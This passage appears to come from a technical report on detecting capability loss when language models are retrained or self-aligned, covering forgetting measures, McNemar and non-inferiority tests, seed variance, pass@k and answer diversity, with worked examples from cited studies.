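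In the example above, suppose the second run of M1 loses 72 answers and gains 74. Then M3's 80 lost answers are only slightly more than an unchanged model would lose, and there's little sign of forgetting. If the second run instead loses 25 and gains 27, roughly 55 of the 80 need another explanation. A significance test can show whether an excess of that size might still be luck.

The baseline depends on the temperature. Harmon and colleagues used 0.6, so their models would give somewhat different answers each time. At temperature 0, two runs of the same checkpoint agree almost completely, and the baseline drops to about zero. A baseline that low is too strict, because even harmless training can change the answer to a question on which two options were nearly tied. It then helps to train M3 twice with different random seeds and count the flips between the two versions, to see how much the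 answers vary by chance from one training run to another.

One model in their study, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model INTELLECT-2, is close to an accidental baseline because its reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed it. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%. These figures suggest that the formula leaves at least one percentage point of noise for a strong model, and probably more for a weak one.

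### Forgetting as a share of what the model got right

$F$ divides by all questions, so it can make a weak model look safe. A model that got only 20% right can't forget more than 20%. Cho and colleagues divide by the questions that the model answered correctly before training:

$$F_{\text{cond}}=\frac{n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right before}}}=\frac{F}{a_0}$$

They call the complement, $1-F_{\text{cond}}$, retention. In the made-up example, M3 missed 80 of the 700 questions M1 got right, so the conditional forgetting rate is 11.4% and retention is 88.6%.

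In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of Chinese texts. Mean accuracy on the four unrelated tests fell by 2.0 points, which many developers would accept. But retention was 89.6%, so the model now failed about a tenth of the questions it had answered correctly before training. With a learning rate ten times lower, accuracy fell by 0.1 points, retention was 97.0%, and the model learned the new task slightly better.

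The conditional rate makes guessing a worse problem, however, because its denominator includes lucky answers. The self-play seed model could probably answer only about 5% of GPQA questions without guessing, so it would lose about 61% of its right answers on a retest just by guessing again. Cho and colleagues count raw flips without correcting for chance, and two of their four tests have only two answer options. In one comparison, they leave out tests on which the original model got fewer than 200 questions right. A regression study could sensibly adopt this rule, which would exclude GPQA for the self-play models.

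### Forgetting by stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected measures to almost 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. The models came mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 smaller subjects, served as the tests. None of the pairs came from self-play or self-rewarding, so the results show how much forgetting to expect from other common kinds of training. The figures are percentages of all questions, with the lowest and highest totals at each stage:

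| Stage | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

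Harmon and colleagues found moderate forgetting in all but a few models, less than earlier research on sequential training had led them to expect. Forgetting usually decreased with model size. Among the instruction-tuned coding models, it fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion. With training on a small set of reasoning examples, it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion to 3.9% at 32 billion. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting.

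The fourth row is probably the closest comparison for self-alignment, because those runs also started from a model that could follow instructions and used a modest amount of training data. By that standard, 5% corrected forgetting in a self-play run would be unremarkable, but 15% would be worth investigating.

The split by subject shows how much a total can conceal. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B produced 10.8% forgetting and 11.4% backward transfer, nearly a draw:

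| Subject group | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 46.2 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 60.8 | 52.9 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| Maths | 7.3 | 19.3 | 30.5 | 46.9 |
| All groups | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 | 55.1 |

"Known" is the share of answers the model knew, corrected for guessing, and the last row also includes three groups not shown. Maths and science improved greatly and culture fell sharply, but the overall figure rose by only 0.6 points. Maths improved similarly across the instruction-tuned models, and culture was often among the groups that lost most.

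The group names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two BBH tasks, judging sentences about sport and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes trivia, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped subjects partly because their scores moved alike, which tends to increase the contrast between groups. Base models saw worked examples in the prompt, while instruction-tuned models didn't. Those examples make it clear what counts as a plausible sentence about sport, so some of the drop in the culture score may be due to the missing examples.

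Answer format probably accounts for some of the largest totals as well. The 28.8% is for OpenMath2, which was trained on maths but lost 17.1% of the questions in the maths group and gained only 6.9%. Maths training seems unlikely to have caused so large a loss of mathematical ability. A coding model with 7 billion parameters lost 17.7% overall, and when Harmon and colleagues read the outputs of such models, they found answers embedded in Python code and numbers where the test required a letter. The correction for guessing can't remove such errors.

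## Deciding whether a drop exceeds chance

Counting flips shows which answers changed between M1 and M3, but not whether the model got worse. If M3 misses 80 questions that M1 got right and gets 70 right that M1 missed, the net drop of ten could be luck, since M3 might have scored higher than M1 on another set of equally hard questions. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a drop at least as large as the one observed.

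### The error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Suppose the model would get a share $a$ of the whole pool right. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance is $a(1-a)$, and averaging $N$ independent answers divides that variance by $N$. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root:

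$$\mathrm{SE}(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

In the self-rewarding run, M1 answered 795 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly, or 60.3%. The standard error is 1.35 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is 57.6% to 62.9%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM breaks this assumption because a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail its translations too. When Miller treated 2,500 MGSM questions as independent, the standard error was 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

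For the difference between two scores, the simplest method treats their errors as independent and adds the variances. With $a_0$ as the accuracy before training and $a_1$ as the accuracy after it,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(a_0)^2+\mathrm{SE}(a_1)^2},\qquad z=\frac{a_0-a_1}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The $z$-value is the size of the drop in standard errors. If training did no harm, $z$ would exceed 1.645 by chance in 5% of cases, and 5% is the conventional limit for calling a drop significant.

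### The self-rewarding drops

This method needs only published scores and the number of questions. Yuan and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets, but one can check the usual sizes, because every score must equal a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The usual sizes fit for GSM8K, NQ, SIQA and PIQA. The full ARC sets, with 2,376 easy and 1,172 harder questions, don't fit the scores, whereas 2,365 and 1,165 do, so the researchers probably left a few questions out. HellaSwag has so many questions that almost any score would fit. These are the seven tests on which M3 scored below M1:

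| Test | Questions | Drop, M1 to M3 | Unpaired standard error | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,365 | 5.79 | 1.25 | 4.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.70 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| NQ | 3,610 | 3.62 | 1.11 | 3.3 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 3.74 | 1.60 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 4.38 | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.13 | 1.27 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.57 | 1.91 | 1.3 |

The 1.7-point drop on HellaSwag is much stronger evidence of a real regression than the 2.6-point drop on GSM8K, because HellaSwag has almost eight times as many questions. Taken alone, the GSM8K drop could reasonably be due to chance.

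Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suggests combining tests by adding up their $z$-values and dividing by the square root of the number of tests. The combined $z$ for all nine tests, including MMLU and OBQA, which rose slightly, is 6.1. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain the overall decline, but a change in answer format could.

### Why the comparison should be paired

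The unpaired formula is wrong here because M1 and M3 answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes.

To make use of this, give each question a value of 1 if M3 lost it, −1 if M3 gained it and 0 if nothing changed. With $b$ questions lost and $c$ gained, the average of these values is the drop, $d=(b-c)/N$. Their variance is $f-d^2$, where $f=(b+c)/N$ is the flip rate. For a small drop, $d^2$ is negligible, which leaves

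$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}\approx\sqrt{f/N}.$$

If M1's and M3's results on GSM8K were unrelated, one model would be right and the other wrong on 48% of the questions, and the paired and unpaired formulas would give the same standard error. Related models differ on fewer questions, so the paired standard error is smaller. When both models score 50% and differ on 10% of the questions, the unpaired formula overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2.

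### McNemar's test

In the self-play experiments, M4 answered four fewer of the 250 sport questions correctly than M1. Suppose M4 got four questions wrong that M1 had answered correctly, and gained none. If training had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance that all four would be losses is then 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so even in this extreme case the drop is not significant at the 5% level.

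The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the general form of this argument in 1947. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better, so the test ignores them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact, one-sided version, which looks only for losses. It gives the probability of at least $b$ losses among $b+c$ fair tosses:

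$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

Between M1 and M3, the self-rewarding model's score on GSM8K fell from 795 correct answers to 761, a net loss of 34. Yuan and colleagues didn't publish the individual results, so the number of flips is unknown. It makes a big difference:

| Flips | Share of questions | Lost | Gained | One-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 10% | 83 | 49 | 0.002 |
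| 264 | 20% | 149 | 115 | 0.021 |
| 396 | 30% | 215 | 181 | 0.049 |

The same drop of 2.6 points is strong evidence of harm in the first row and borderline in the last. The unpaired calculation gives $p=0.09$. When only the scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of a single score. This implies a flip rate of about $a(1-a)$, or 24% here, and a $p$ of about 0.03. M1 and M3 are more closely related than most pairs of models, so the true flip rate may well be lower. It could be calculated from a published file showing whether each model answered each question correctly.

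### A case study on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues built their test for compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its weights. They ran the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard on Llama and Mistral models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, pooled across all six benchmarks, with gains shown as negative drops. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

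| Model and change | Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Drop | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, pruned and distilled | 2,981 | 2,325 | 21.0% | 2.59 | about $10^{-19}$ |

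Running the same model again changed the score on 331 questions because of small rounding errors. Other changes that should make no difference, such as different hardware, flipped up to 2.8% of the answers. The test correctly found no degradation in any of these runs. The second and third rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the 8-bit cache shows a loss. A high flip rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has got worse.

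Kübler and colleagues highlight detecting a drop as small as 0.3 points, on the 70-billion-parameter model, but this is their least secure detection. They tested 13 compressed models, so even if none were worse than the original, there would be roughly a 28% chance of at least one $p$-value of 0.025 or lower. The drop of 0.79 points is far more convincing.

### Combining several benchmarks

The $p$-values in the table come from the pooled test, which adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and treats them as one large test. Kübler and colleagues also propose two alternatives:

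- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its standard error, then simulates coin tosses to see how often luck would produce a worst result that extreme.
- Fisher's method calculates a $p$-value $p_i$ for each benchmark and adds them up as $-2\sum\ln p_i$. If no benchmark has really fallen, the sum follows a known distribution, chi-squared with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

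In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread over all benchmarks, and the max-drop test was best when only one benchmark had fallen. Fisher's method did reasonably well in both situations. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights lost 17 correct answers on GPQA and gained four, but changed little overall. The pooled $p$ was 0.21 and the max-drop $p$ was 0.014.

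Kübler and colleagues report a degradation if any of the three tests gives a $p$ below 5%. That rule could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though the rate was lower in their simulations. An evaluator who wants to keep it at 5% should choose one test in advance.

### What carries over to retrained models

The coin argument applies however the second model was made, so McNemar's test works just as well for comparing M1 and M3. Pooling benchmarks is more of a problem than it is with compression, which rarely improves a model. Self-alignment often raises some scores while lowering others, and pooling lets the gains cancel the losses. In Chen and colleagues' self-play run, pooling MMLU and GSM8K would show a gain and hide the loss on MMLU.

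The pruned and distilled model had the same problem. It got worse on MATH and MMLU-Pro but better on MuSR and IFEval, and Fisher's method gave far stronger evidence of degradation ($p$ of about $10^{-35}$) than pooling did. This model is the closest in the study to a retrained model, because distillation trains a model on another model's outputs. For self-alignment, it makes sense to pool only tests of the same ability, and to use Fisher's method or the max-drop test across abilities.

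Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since they take time to run and add no evidence. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with slight randomness, and the score never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions still included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression. The advice is riskier for retrained models, because retraining may change answers that a little random noise doesn't, and forgetting would be clearest on questions that M1 always gets right.

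### The smallest drop a test can detect

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out whether it has enough questions. A drop is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true drop must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest drop that the test can reliably detect is therefore

$$\delta=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{f/N}\approx2.49\sqrt{f/N}.$$

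In percentage points, this gives:

| Test | Questions | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| MuSR | 756 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

An evaluator using HumanEval would miss most regressions of the size seen in self-alignment. A small surplus of losses is also harder to detect when more answers change in both directions. The evaluator can estimate this flip rate from an earlier round or from a trial run on part of the test.

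### Showing that any loss is small

A result of "no significant drop" may only mean that the test was too small. Showing that a model has kept its ability takes a different calculation. The evaluator first states a tolerated margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then checks that the data rule out anything larger. With 95% confidence, the true loss is below

$$L=d+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

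If $L$ is smaller than the margin, the model passes. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Between M1 and M3, the self-rewarding models' scores rose by 0.03 points on MMLU and 0.8 points on OBQA. For MMLU, $L$ is 0.9 points, even with the larger, unpaired standard error of 0.55. For OBQA, which has only 500 questions and a standard error of 3.1, $L$ is 4.3 points. The claim that the models "did not lose ability" therefore holds on MMLU with a margin of one point, but on OBQA only with a margin of about four points or more.

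A drop can also be statistically significant but acceptable. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 8-bit cache, the drop was 0.29 points and $L$ is about 0.5, so the model would pass if the allowed margin were one point.

The size of the margin depends on how the model will be used and can't be derived from statistics alone. Kübler and colleagues criticise an earlier study for treating any drop of up to two points as negligible without justifying that figure. The evaluator should at least choose the margin before seeing the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and also checks its procedure on two samples from the same model. The margin must also be at least $2.49\sqrt{f/N}$, the quantity in the table above, to give a model that has lost nothing an 80% chance of passing. On GSM8K with 20% flips, that is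 3.1 points.

### Many tests and many rounds

At the 5% level, one in 20 comparisons with no real drop looks like a regression. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Running all nine after each of four rounds makes 36 comparisons, and at least one false alarm becomes very likely.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. For nine tests, the limit becomes 0.56%, which corresponds to a $z$ of 2.54. The self-rewarding drops on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and NQ pass this limit even without pairing, but those on SIQA, ARC-Challenge and PIQA don't. However, the correction also increases the smallest detectable drop by about a third.

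Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 19 variants of DPO with the original on GSM8K and corrected the significance threshold for the number of comparisons. One variant scored 4.1 points higher than the original, with a $p$ of 0.013. That would have been significant in a single comparison, but the corrected threshold was 0.0026, so Li did not count it as an improvement. The only variant that differed significantly from the original after the correction scored 11.5 points lower.

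Correcting for every round as well may be too strict, because successive models are similar and so their results aren't independent. It is better to name the main comparison in advance, usually the final model against M1, and use the rounds in between as a guide to where a drop began.

Choosing the best round by its test score creates a different bias. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and any two of them differ on 20% of the GSM8K questions. The highest of the five scores will be about one point too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest checkpoint. That is enough to hide a small regression. Developers can avoid this bias by picking the round on one set of questions and measuring the regression on another.

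### Randomness in the answers

When a model answers at a temperature above 0, its score also varies from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the same model sampled twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang divides the total variance into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance from the questions}+\text{variance from the answers}$$

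Sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the noise from the answers. Wang found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, this noise was usually larger than the noise from the questions, so repetition can help a lot. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Counting ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results makes the $p$-value far too small. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's scores on each question and take the difference between the two averages. They then randomly keep or reverse the sign of each difference, many thousands of times, and count how often the overall drop is at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test gives almost the same result as McNemar's test when each model answers each question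 only once.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, unless people will use the model at that setting. A temperature of 0 removes the noise within each question but increases the differences between questions, because the model then gets each one either always right or always wrong. It can also change the average score.

### Variation between training runs

These tests can show only whether one particular M3 is worse than one particular M1, not whether the training method would cause the same drop again. A new random seed changes the order of the training examples, and in self-alignment it can also change the answers that the model trains on. The resulting M3 might score higher or lower, and a single run isn't enough to estimate by how much.

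Researchers who repeated their training found very different amounts of variation:

- *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) is the closest to self-alignment. With three seeds on a small Gemma model, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on any benchmark, and only 0.1 on MMLU when the model reasoned before answering.
- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds.
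- Li trained a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters with DPO on pairs generated through self-play. The standard deviation on GSM8K was 2.27 points over five seeds, but 0.61 over three seeds in another set of runs.
- Kirouane and Petrocheilos got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds in their Greek study. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect a difference of 6.3 points reliably, and about 40 for 3.2 points.

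Li also found that a bug had made runs with different seeds identical. A standard deviation of exactly zero between training runs is therefore a reason to check the code.

Adding this variation can change whether a drop counts as significant. Assuming 20% flips, the 2.6-point fall on GSM8K has a standard error of 1.2 points and a $z$ of 2.1. If the score also varies between training runs by 1 point, the combined error is $\sqrt{1.2^2+1^2}$, or about 1.6, and $z$ falls to 1.6. With Li's larger figure of 2.27, $z$ falls to 1.0. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports a similar result for chrF++, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference. Paired tests on the individual examples distinguished some of the models, but the variation between three training seeds was too large to distinguish any.

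Some benchmarks seem more sensitive to the seed than others. Wang compared models whose training differed only in the seed and found significant differences on NQ more often than chance would produce, but less often on HellaSwag. The drops that Yuan and colleagues report on those two tests both have a $z$ of 3.3, but the HellaSwag drop is probably more likely to recur.

To test the method, a developer has to repeat the whole loop from M1, including generating and scoring new answers. Repeating only the last training step would leave out the variation from earlier rounds. Three runs are a practical minimum, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the drops from three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average drop must be at least 1.7 points to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided $t$-test.

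## Losses that first-answer accuracy does not show

A significance test can only detect a loss that affects the score, and most benchmark scores depend on one answer per question. Suppose M1 solves a hard problem once in 25 attempts and M3 never does. Both will probably fail on the first try, so their accuracy on that problem looks the same. If M3 has also become more reliable on easier problems, its overall accuracy goes up. An evaluator has to sample many answers to each question to find losses like this.

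### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, averaged over the questions. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, and replacing it with the observed share of correct answers gives a result that is too low on average. The unbiased method is to sample $n$ answers, with $n\ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

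$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain only wrong ones. It is zero when there are fewer than $k$ wrong answers. For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, which is ordinary accuracy.

Here is a made-up example with 100 answers to each of four questions:

| Question | M1: correct | M1: pass@50 | M3: correct | M3: pass@50 |
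|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 95 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 100% | 80 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 94.1% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 75.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 26.5 | 92.3% | 44.0 | 62.5% |

Pass@1 rises from 26.5% to 44.0%, while pass@50 falls by 30 percentage points. M3 may still be able to solve question 4, because a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt fails 100 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs many questions before drawing a conclusion.

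Rewarding correct answers can cause such losses because training uses only the answers that the model samples. A rare correct solution can disappear before training has reinforced it. In theory, if every correct answer earns the same reward and every wrong one earns nothing, the closed form behind DPO multiplies the probability of all correct answers by the same factor before rescaling, so the chance of success rises on every question. But if the model samples eight answers, a question that it solves 1% of the time yields no correct answer in 92% of cases. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the model then learns nothing from such questions, while training on easier ones makes its answers less varied in general.

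Zhou sorts problems by the original model's success rate and expects most losses to be among those it solves roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time. The sorting is useful, but Zhou's counts are inconsistent because the tables list an average of 654 lost problems in that group and only 201 across all groups.

The risk differs between self-alignment methods. Self-rewarding samples four answers per prompt, so a correct answer with a 1% chance appears for only about 4% of such prompts. Self-play always trains the model on the dataset's answer, even if the model was unlikely to find it, but can make the model's own correct alternatives less likely.

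### Three loops with checked answers

The most direct evidence on repeated self-training comes from Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?* They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on each of four tasks: GSM8K, MATH, the coding test MBPP, and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life. M1 learned from the reference solutions in the training set. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to each training question at a temperature of 0.75, and a check against the known answer marked each one right or wrong. The three loops used the results differently:

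- Iterative SFT fine-tunes the model on its correct answers.
- Iterative DPO trains it to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones.
- Iterative SFT-DPO alternates between the two.

No model judges the answers here, so bad self-judging can't cause any problems. But the check covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number still gets into the training data.

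For each loop, the table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint, with one answer per question at temperature 0:

| Model | Test | M1 | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | SFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | MBPP | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
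| Mistral 7B | MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MBPP | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Accuracy rose in every case, though choosing the best checkpoint by its test score slightly overstates the gains. Some gains were tiny, such as Mistral's 0.6 points on MBPP, which is three questions out of 500. Gains on MATH were mostly below 4 points. Accuracy levelled off or dipped after four or five iterations. Wu and colleagues count the supervised step that produced M1 as the first iteration, so three or four of these used self-written data.

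They also looked for a way to predict which loop would work best. When more than half of M1's sampled answers were correct, one of the two loops with DPO worked best, and otherwise iterative SFT usually did. This rule holds in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They probably measured this share of correct answers on training questions, since it was 54% for Llama 2 on MBPP, while M1's test accuracy was 19%.

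### Were the newly solved problems new?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the "improvement problems", which a later Mistral model answered correctly at temperature 0 and M1 did not, and let M1 try each one up to 64 times. M1 solved nearly all of them, on all four tasks and for all three loops. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce.

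The result means little on CommonsenseQA, because 64 random guesses among five options are almost certain to include the right one. It is more convincing on GSM8K and MBPP, where guessing rarely works. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same result with reinforcement learning. After training, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the original had failed at temperature 0. The original solved all 29 within 64 samples and had a pass@1 of 23.5% on these problems, so it was already close to solving many of them.

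One GSM8K problem illustrates answer selection. The task is to find how many grams of crisps someone can eat with 200 calories left, if a 300-gram bag has five servings of 250 calories each. M1's first answer was 1,050 grams, more than three times the weight of the bag. Samples from the early models already included the correct answer of 48 grams, calculated either as four fifths of a 60-gram serving or as 16% of the bag. Two of the later models gave 48 as their first answer, both by calculating 16% of the bag.

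This test shows that the later models learned to solve few problems that were beyond M1, but it can't show whether they lost the ability to solve any that M1 could. Checking for losses would require sampling the later models on the problems that M1 solves occasionally, as many times as M1 was sampled, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

### Less variety and uneven transfer

They did measure the variety of the answers. Every model wrote 50 answers to each test question, and they compared the correct answers with one another and the incorrect ones with one another, using three measures:

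$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{unique }n\text{-grams}}{\text{all }n\text{-grams}},\qquad \text{embedding distance}=1-\overline{\cos(u,v)},\qquad D_{eq}=\frac{\text{unique equations}}{\text{all equations}}$$

An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ words, and Wu and colleagues averaged the first measure over $n$ from 1 to 5. The second measure uses a separate network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The bar stands for the average over all pairs of answers $u$ and $v$, and cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The third measure applies only to maths.

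Diversity fell from round to round on all three measures, in all three loops, and among both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT. Part of the fall among correct answers may be an artefact of set size, because later models get more answers right, and a larger set of answers has a higher proportion of repeated words and equations. But average embedding distance also fell, and it doesn't depend on set size in this way. The diversity of incorrect answers fell too, although there were fewer of them.

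Wu and colleagues also tested how well the gains transferred. They took the Mistral models trained on GSM8K and gave them the algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and SFT-DPO lowered accuracy on these problems, whereas iterative DPO raised it. In all three loops, the gap between easy and hard problems widened, measured as

$$\text{group disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy at level 1}-\text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}.$$

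They conclude that iterative DPO improved on easy problems "at the expense of solving more complex ones". A larger disparity can't by itself establish that performance on complex problems fell. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% at level 1 and stays at 5% at level 5, the disparity rises from 0.875 to 0.90, even though accuracy hasn't fallen at either level. The lower accuracy after the two loops with supervised steps is better evidence of a regression.

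Even that may not hold for larger models. When Wu and colleagues ran SFT-DPO on Llama 2 70B, answers again became less varied, but transfer to MATH improved. They suggest that the model's size explains the improvement. But the 70B run also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and this could equally explain the improvement.

### Does training on checked answers widen the range?

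Since 2025, researchers have had a larger debate about the same question in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. It is similar to the loops above but usually updates the model after every small batch.

The strongest case that such training only sharpens existing ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level maths problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. Another 821 problems served as the test:

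| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the test problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Even if a fifth of the problems had switched between solved and unsolved, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so poor generalisation does not fully explain the drop.

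The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US maths competition, a base model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts. A version that other researchers had trained with GRPO solved 19 of those 23 and no others. This could be luck, since four losses and no gains would occur 1 time in 16 if losses and gains were equally likely, but Yue and colleagues found similar overlap on coding problems.

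AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, it did so for five of the six they could judge.

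However, their results for other algorithms suggest that accuracy can rise without narrowing the range of problems a model can solve. RLOO and Reinforce++ reached 28.1 and 28.0 on test pass@1, almost the same as GRPO after 450 steps. Their pass@256 was 69.2 and 69.7, no lower than the base model's. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), plain reinforcement learning likewise lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a teacher model also demonstrated about 20 problems per round near the limit of what each model could do, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the original models'. That gain depended on outside help, which a self-alignment loop would not have.

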